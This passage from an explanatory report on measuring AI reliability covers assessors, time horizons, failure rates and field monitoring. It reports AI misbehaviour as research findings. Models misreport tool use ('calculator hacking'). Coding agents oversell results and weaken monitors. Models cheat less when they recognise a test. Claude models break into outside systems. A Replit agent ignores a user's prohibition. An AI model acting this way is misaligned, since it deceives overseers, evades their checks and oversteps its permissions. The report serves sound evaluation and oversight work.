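On familiar tasks, the assessor had trained on other questions from the same task. For the other two columns, Zhou and colleagues excluded whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The *Nature* version reports nearly identical results for the demand levels, with 0.838 on familiar tasks, 0.811 on new tasks and 0.747 on new benchmarks. Two captions in its supplement seem to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks, which would reverse the last two figures.

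On familiar tasks, the assessor that uses the scales and the trained Llama discriminate equally well. The scale-based assessor is better calibrated, with an error of 0.01 compared with the Llama's 0.04. Once the questions had ratings, it trained in four seconds on a laptop processor, whereas the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used numbers to represent the words did slightly worse than chance, like the shop's assessor that had learned to predict failure on questions about kettles.

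*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the method of the same name, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models like GPT-4o. This figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. If so, it measures how well the assessor ranked successes above failures, not the share of its predictions that were right.

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 10% of requests wrong, and staff can recheck the 20% of decisions that an assessor rates riskiest. If the assessor's scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 would let staff catch about 65% of the errors, so even a good assessor would leave about a third uncaught. With an AUROC of 0.75, staff would catch about half, and if they chose decisions at random, they would catch 20%.

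### Why predictions get worse on new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline from 0.84 to 0.75. First, the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and many have combinations that the others lack, so an assessor trained without the chemistry benchmark, for example, has to extrapolate. Second, the benchmarks include too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Consistent with this, the AUROC fell more for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (from 0.85 to 0.71) than for GPT-4o (from 0.88 to 0.83). Zhou and colleagues expect a broader set of questions to reverse most of the decline, but they haven't shown that it does.

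Much of the success of language models on these benchmarks can be predicted without measuring any ability, which suggests another reason for caution. In the study's additional tests, an assessor that used only how unusual a question was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess reached an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. An assessor that used only the other 16 scales also worked well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the two sets of information overlap.

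A single difficulty rating also predicts success fairly well. An assessor using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 scored 0.73 on familiar tasks. In the hardest setting, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the full set of 18 scales. The scales predict better and help explain the predictions, but on an unfamiliar benchmark most of their advantage over guessing comes from information that one crude rating also contains.

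Assessors of this kind cannot predict some failures. Two wordings of the same request would normally get the same demand levels, so the assessor would predict the same result for both, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. The assessor also cannot predict which of several identical runs will fail.

The scales also cover only written questions, with no images or tools, and the strongest of the 15 models, o1, is now far behind the best models. Newer models would answer so many of the questions correctly that the scales would need levels above 5. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's secondary authors, looks forward to adding scales for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A propensity scale might have been more relevant than an ability scale to the Replit agent, which kept changing code after its user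 had forbidden it to.

### Predicting a model's scores from 16 questions

Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of answers from each model. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) asked how few answers would be enough to predict a model's average score on tasks it hadn't yet been given.

They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its basic form, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty *d* and a sharpness *a*:

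chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

If the ability equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The sharpness determines how quickly that chance changes as the gap between them grows. Software finds the values that best fit a large table of past results, so no one rates the questions in advance. Krumdick and colleagues extended this to one general ability and several more specialised ones.

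Past results also help choose the next question. The information a question gives about ability is proportional to *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones and *p* is the chance of a right answer. For questions with the same *a*, one with a 50% chance is about five times as informative as one with a 95% chance. The software updates its estimate of ability after each answer and picks the question that should most improve its predictions for the target tasks.

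Krumdick and colleagues collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each trial, their software was trained on the results of 55 models and predicted the scores of the other 10. Its predictions for 112 tasks it hadn't sampled were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions, and less than 6 after 128. Choosing questions that used fewer tokens where possible cut the text a model had to read and write from 141,000 tokens to 22,000, and the predictions were just as accurate.

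Part of the remaining error is noise in the scores. Each actual score comes from only 128 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, such a score would be about 3 points off on average, so even someone who knew the true accuracy couldn't predict the score perfectly.

The method takes few resources to compare a new model with older ones on established tasks. It is less helpful to the shop, because it requires results from dozens of other models on the target questions. It would also give the shop only an expected average, which could be 7 points too high, and would not identify which customers would get a wrong decision. The main results exclude models that reason at length before answering, although a preliminary analysis suggested that the method works for them too.

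By contrast, the 18 scales describe each model separately and can apply to a question that no model has answered. A few well-chosen questions can therefore help to shortlist models, and an assessor can then help to decide which tasks to give the chosen one.

### Time horizons

One of the 18 scales, the time a competent person would need to complete a task, is the basis of a widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to predict how well agents will do on longer tasks.

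*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human completion time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

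AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that METR expects the model to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though the model itself might finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can work for that long, or that it succeeds at every shorter task.

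METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to keep up with improving models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (METR, November 2026) reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year.

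### What a higher success rate costs

Few users would accept an agent that fails half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed more often. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. The chance of getting through the whole task then halves with every additional horizon's length, just as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

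chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving for *t* gives the longest task for any required success rate *P*:

*t* = *h* × ln *P* / ln 0.5

For 80%, this is *h* × 0.223 / 0.693, or about a third of *h*. The table applies the formula to a horizon of 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
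| 50% | all of it | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.3 minutes |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long agents take to become reliable at tasks of a given length. Increasing a horizon seventyfold takes about six doublings. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and Ord's model were right, agents would reach 99% success on 27-hour tasks about 22 months after reaching 50%.

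### Where the constant failure rate breaks down

METR also measures 80% horizons, which can be used to check Ord's formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts 19 minutes, which is fairly close. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 93 minutes from its 50% horizon, but METR measured only 27. Its success rate fell below 80% on much shorter tasks than the formula predicts, and then declined more slowly as tasks got longer.

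Differences between tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent handles two equally common kinds of task, each with a constant failure rate. Its 50% horizon is 40 hours for routine coding and 1 hour for work with an unfamiliar tool. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 3.9 hours, from which Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 76 minutes. The actual 80% horizon would be 42 minutes, because the agent would often fail even short tasks with the unfamiliar tool. On tasks of many hours, the overall success rate would fall more slowly with length, because nearly all the remaining successes would be on routine coding.

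In that example, a user who could tell the two kinds of task apart could predict success much better. The 80% horizon would be nearly 13 hours for routine coding and 19 minutes for work with the unfamiliar tool. A single horizon doesn't show this difference, but an assessor might detect it.

The failure rate may also change during a task. An agent that tests its own code can repair some of its mistakes before they make it fail the task. But an agent that misreads an instruction at the start has already failed, however short the rest of the task is.

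The choice of curve matters even more for higher success rates. METR's own curve is different from Ord's. It assumes that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, follow this rule:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*

The exponent *b* sets how steeply success declines. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so the two measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 give a *b* of about 0.58. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and the curve gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. Ord's model gives 4.2 minutes for the same agent. Both figures are extrapolations, and 7 seconds is so far below the lengths where most of the evidence lies that it probably reflects the choice of curve more than the agent's reliability. A direct test of 99% reliability at one length would take about 300 independent tasks without a failure, by the rule of three.

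The shop should be especially careful about applying a time horizon to refunds. Checking a return takes a person perhaps two minutes, and Ord's model with a 27-hour horizon would predict success 99.9% of the time. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and length is only one source of difficulty. The time a person needs was only the eighth most useful of the 19 figures that Zhou and colleagues gave their assessor, although their questions were much shorter than METR's longest tasks. A return on day 30 takes a person no longer to check than one on day 12, so the shop can't tell from the length of the task that its assistant gets day 30 wrong.

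## Records from systems in use

If nobody at the shop tests a return on day 30, a customer will eventually request one. Real use also brings half-finished messages, database outages and people who argue, often in combinations no tester would have thought of. It can expose new kinds of fault, too. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and know of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 releases they studied.

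Records of use can also show how much a system was used, such as how many requests it handled, which incident stories leave out. Ten wrong refunds in a month would be a failure rate of 5% if an assistant handled 200 requests, but 0.005% if it handled 200,000. For other systems, the unit might be miles or hours.

### Failures per mile

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019, along with the miles driven. The last column is calculated from their standard errors.

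| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | 95% interval for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Zoox had about seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo. Waymo had the highest total, almost four times Zoox's, because its cars drove much further.

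To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues fitted this model to each company's monthly totals:

expected disengagements = miles driven that month × *e*^(α + β × month number)

α sets the company's starting rate and β sets the trend. Waymo's β was −0.021, so each month's rate was *e*^(−0.021), or 0.979, times the previous month's. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 22% over a year.

The fall could still be due to chance. The simplest check assumes that disengagements happen independently, so the variance of a monthly count equals its average. But real events often cluster, for instance when roadworks cause disengagements in several cars in the same week. If disengagements always came in pairs, a month with an expected count of 40 would have an average of 20 independent pairs, and the variance of the count would be 80 instead of 40.

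Pan and colleagues measured this effect by calculating (observed − expected)² / expected for each month. They added up the results and divided by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of months minus the number of fitted values. Independent events give a result near 1. Waymo's result was 2.03, about what events occurring in pairs would give, so its standard error had to increase by a factor of √2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016.

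Before the correction, the 95% interval for Waymo's β ran from −0.043 to just above zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. Afterwards it ran from −0.052 to +0.010, and the trend was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that it was right to keep monitoring Waymo instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction.

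Even a clear trend in disengagements is an imperfect measure of how safety is changing. A disengagement doesn't necessarily involve a crash, and a car's dangerous behavior isn't counted if nobody takes over.

### The records an agent would need

The same calculation would work for the shop's refund agent if the shop kept equivalent records.

| Part of the analysis | Driverless car | Refund agent |
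|---|---|---|
| Event, defined in advance | Exit from autonomous mode | Refund against policy, or access to the wrong account |
| Exposure | Miles | Tool calls or hours of work |
| Conditions | Company and month | Versions of the model, prompt, tools, memory and policy |

Pan and colleagues also want each log to record what information the agent retrieved, which permissions the software checked, when people stepped in, how severe any failure was and what staff did about it. Nobody has yet built a repository that combines such records with data on exposure. An existing registry of agent incidents helps people find similar cases, but they can't use it to estimate a failure rate.

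Some researchers now count failures per session. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model used a detailed rubric to check each session for two behaviours. "Overselling" meant making misleading claims of success, as when an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening checks on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

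| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A failure rate therefore describes a model together with its users and tasks. A company that applied the SWE-chat figure to Transluce's programmers would have expected about 70 severe cases of monitor evasion in their 3,671 sessions. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because users didn't choose models at random and may have given some of them harder work. Session counts measure exposure only roughly, since one session may involve two tool calls and another two hundred.

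### Monitoring week by week

The shop can check whether its pre-launch results still hold by having software send the assistant sentinel questions, which are fixed requests with known right answers, on a schedule. Because the questions never change, a falling score suggests that the assistant or its tools have changed, not the customers.

The shop then has to decide how large a drop should raise an alarm. Suppose the shop sends 200 sentinel questions a week, and the assistant has a 5% chance of failing each one. The assistant will fail about 10 in a typical week, but sometimes more.

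| Alarm threshold | False alarms if nothing changes | Chance of an alarm in a given week if the failure rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more failures | about 2 a year | 86% |
| 20 or more failures | about 1 in 7 years | just over half |

With a lower threshold, staff find problems sooner but waste more time on false alarms. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing the method by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from late detection.

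In practice, the shop would first have to measure the ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The average difference should be zero, and the scatter around zero shows how much apparent change is noise. In tests on two small open models, the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than from the AI judge that scored their answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

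Kaplan's results are also a reason to score related questions separately, such as those about day-30 returns. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

The shop has to separately track changes in what customers send, because sentinel questions can't reveal them. Software can convert each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then check whether this month's lists differ from those at launch. Simple counts also help. If messages about day-30 returns jump after Christmas, staff should look at how the assistant handles them, even if nobody has complained.

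Overrides, where staff reverse a decision, are closer to a direct measure of failure, but they also need to be divided by the number of decisions reviewed. If staff reverse 12 of the 400 decisions they review in March and 24 of 800 in April, the override rate is 3% in both months. If they review only decisions that the assistant made with low confidence, that rate is weak evidence about the rest. Checking a random sample of all decisions would give a fairer estimate.

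In the last step, incident review, staff record the version of the system, the severity, the likely cause and the repair for each failure, and later compare the failure rate before and after the repair. Pan and colleagues count a revised prompt or a retrained model as a repair. Some monitoring of agents has to happen before an action takes effect. Pan and colleagues recommend that a separate program, which the agent can't switch off, check each proposed action against what the task allows. The program can then log more, block the action or isolate the whole system.

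*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) re-examined three tools designed to detect wrong answers automatically in older kinds of network, mostly ones that classify images or tables of data. One of them, SelfChecker, raises an alarm when most of a network's internal layers indicate a different answer from the one the network gives. In its developers' tests on images, it flagged 61% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. At those rates, about three fifths of the alarms would be genuine for a network that is wrong 5% of the time, but fewer than a quarter for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The replication team struggled to reproduce results for SelfChecker and another tool, DeepInfer, even with the original materials, and had more trouble with new data.

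### Models that change under the same name

A sentinel score can fall even when the shop has changed nothing, because providers update models without renaming them. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks and found that performance had changed considerably, sometimes for the worse. GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which partly explained its lower scores.

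A model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't been updated. Kaplan reports that, in tests by Chen and colleagues, repeated answers from an unchanged version differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other, so only larger differences are good evidence of an update. Another project, ChatLog, tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly small shifts, below 5%. Whether users notice an update probably depends on what they use the model for.

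Kaplan describes newer work with similar findings. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But neither they nor the researchers in the earlier studies stated the smallest change they could have detected.

An update can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, extra training to write insecure code made a model give alarming answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. A provider that improves its model's coding ability could conceivably alter how the shop's assistant handles refunds, so the sentinel questions should cover more than the feature that changed.

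A model's behaviour can depend on its settings as well as its version. Kaplan gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved as it did after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. A difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so the results don't show how often real updates cause such changes. But they suggest that an organisation that turns off reasoning to save money should treat the result as an untested system.

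A system's behaviour can vary a good deal even when no new model is released. Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT's records that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during deployment.

### Checking forecasts against real use

Developers often test new models with prompts chosen because they are difficult or dangerous, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried a method based on real conversations:

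1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an AI grader to count each kind of misbehaviour, and treat the rates as forecasts.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release.

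The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts were correct in 7, no better than chance.

It predicted exact rates less well. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked just as well overall, since many of the rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software that replayed the conversations and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

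The shop could do something similar before switching models by sending last month's requests to the new assistant with the payment tool disconnected. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may call a tool that the old one never used. Williams and colleagues had another language model generate the tools' responses, using past records and a copy of the code the agent was working on. When a third model was asked to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

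Outside researchers rarely have recent conversations to replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often five OpenAI models would misbehave. On average, the predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly close for such old data. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work that agents now do.

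Simply replaying recorded conversations will usually miss very rare failures. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Models that can recognise a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over most tests is that they look like real use. Williams and colleagues showed complete sessions to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. The copies labelled 99–100% of the sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", gave the tests away.

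A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily reason about being tested while it works. In 27% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Its reasoning never mentioned this on the programming and mathematics tests.

The most important question is whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and the evidence is mixed. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only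 a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for the same effect inside its models by using interpretability tools on transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. OpenAI also states that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

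Other studies found less cause for concern. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. Those experiments used small models, though, and Fable 5.2's results suggest that a newer model can differ sharply from its predecessor.

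The rule of three applies to real use only if the assistant treats test requests like real ones. If it behaves better whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials support a low failure rate only in tests, and running more trials won't change that.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, this problem affected a claim with much higher stakes than refunds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. A misaligned model acts on aims or tendencies its developer didn't intend. The argument relied partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. Anthropic listed as one limitation that the models' awareness of being tested might be more common than the company believed.

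Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

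These judgements are compatible. A fire inspector can consider a warehouse safe because it holds nothing flammable, while doubting that the alarms work. The inspector would have to reassess the warehouse if the owner began storing petrol there. Similarly, Anthropic's models are becoming more capable, so their safety may need reassessing.

METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the assessment of its alignment.

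Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They concluded that the evidence wasn't enough to confidently rule out misalignment, not that the models were misaligned.

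OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, but it can't show what a model would do in a situation that hasn't yet arisen.

### What field records leave out

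Records contain only the failures that somebody noticed. Suppose 10 customers complain that an AI assistant wrongly refused them refunds. If one wronged customer in 20 complains, the assistant made about 200 mistakes, and if one in 50 does, about 500. The complaints alone can't show which rate is right. If the assistant learned to refuse more politely, complaints might fall while the number of mistakes stayed the same.

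Searching logs can uncover serious incidents, but it can also miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff found a fourth case, from January, only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

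Changes in use can also hide a change in the system. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of routine requests and 10% of hard ones, and one in ten requests is hard. Its overall failure rate is 1.9%. A new version fails on 0.8% of routine requests and 8% of hard ones. Staff come to trust it and give it more of the hard requests, until three in ten are hard. The overall failure rate rises to about 3%, although the new version is better at both kinds of request. The shop would see the improvement only if it had recorded which requests were hard.

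Records can show when failures became more common but not why. If the shop switches to a new model in the week after Christmas and wrong refunds double, the cause could be the model, the rush of day-30 returns or temporary staff who log deliveries incorrectly. Sending a randomly chosen half of the requests to the old model would help separate the model's effect from the rest, because the season and the staff would affect both halves equally. The shop can do that only while its provider still offers the old model.

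## Combining the evidence into a reliability claim

Repeated runs, reworded requests, stated confidence and field records measure different properties, and an AI agent can do well on some and badly on others. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several of these properties on the same agents, so the results can be compared directly. A shop that wants to let an agent pay refunds has to turn such measurements into a claim about its own agent.

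### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues started from the ways engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery, where four concerns recurred: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety" narrowly to mean that failures do limited harm, and "predictability" to mean only how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. They split the four dimensions into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

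| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Compares success and failure across repeated runs |
| | Types of action | Compares how often each run uses each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | Compares the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Compares cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
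| | Environment | The same, with renamed fields and new data formats |
| | Wording | The same, with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity when it does break one |

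The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

Even a separate safety score can hide this problem. The score equals 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 8% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, scores 0.98, the same as an agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks with the maximum severity of 1.

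The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 GAIA questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, where customers ask about bookings, cancellations and refunds. They excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

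Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In another condition, the test software gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of its actions for broken rules.

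### Scoring consistency with five runs

The formula for outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. Agents A and B, from the comparison of pass@k and pass^k, both solve 90% of tasks on average. Agent A always solves the same tasks, so its *p* is either 1 or 0 on each task. The formula gives 1 for both values, so Agent A scores 1.0. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving every task, so it scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64.

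An agent that fails every task also scores 1.0 for outcome consistency, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents.

Running each task only five times also makes agents look steadier than they are. Agent B would succeed in all five runs on 59% of tasks, and each of those tasks would score 1. Its measured score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.20. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that had the same number of runs per task.

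The first version of the study used a formula that gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04. Four readers reported the mistake, and the published version includes the correction.

### Large gains in accuracy, smaller ones in reliability

The tracker's scores vary much more on some measures than on others.

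| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that about two years of rapid progress in accuracy produced only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Calibration clearly improved. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which tasks it got wrong.

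How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. From the least to the most reliable agent overall, the error rate falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. These proportional drops are much closer to each other than the gains in raw scores are. Robustness also had little room to rise, since even weak agents scored highly on it.

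In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability may still be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending their trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect the trend to stay straight, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

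### Where the results agree and clash

Calibration can improve even if an agent has learned nothing about its own mistakes. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.10. This may explain part of the trend in the study, but it can't explain every result, since Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA.

The Brier measure has a similar weakness. An agent that always states its own average success rate scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.84 when it is right 80% of the time. On the tracker's figures, only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by doing this. Rabanser and colleagues meant their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one depends on it, so some of the gain in overall reliability may be a gain in accuracy.

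The results for robustness seem to clash. Most agents coped well when tools failed but were more sensitive to rewording, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. The fault test may have been too gentle. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. A fault would then reach the agent in only about 2% of calls:

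0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The effect of rewording also depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent at τ-bench's airline desk has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading has a limited effect, whereas an agent searching the web may start by looking for the wrong thing. This is encouraging for a shop whose agent can take only a few actions.

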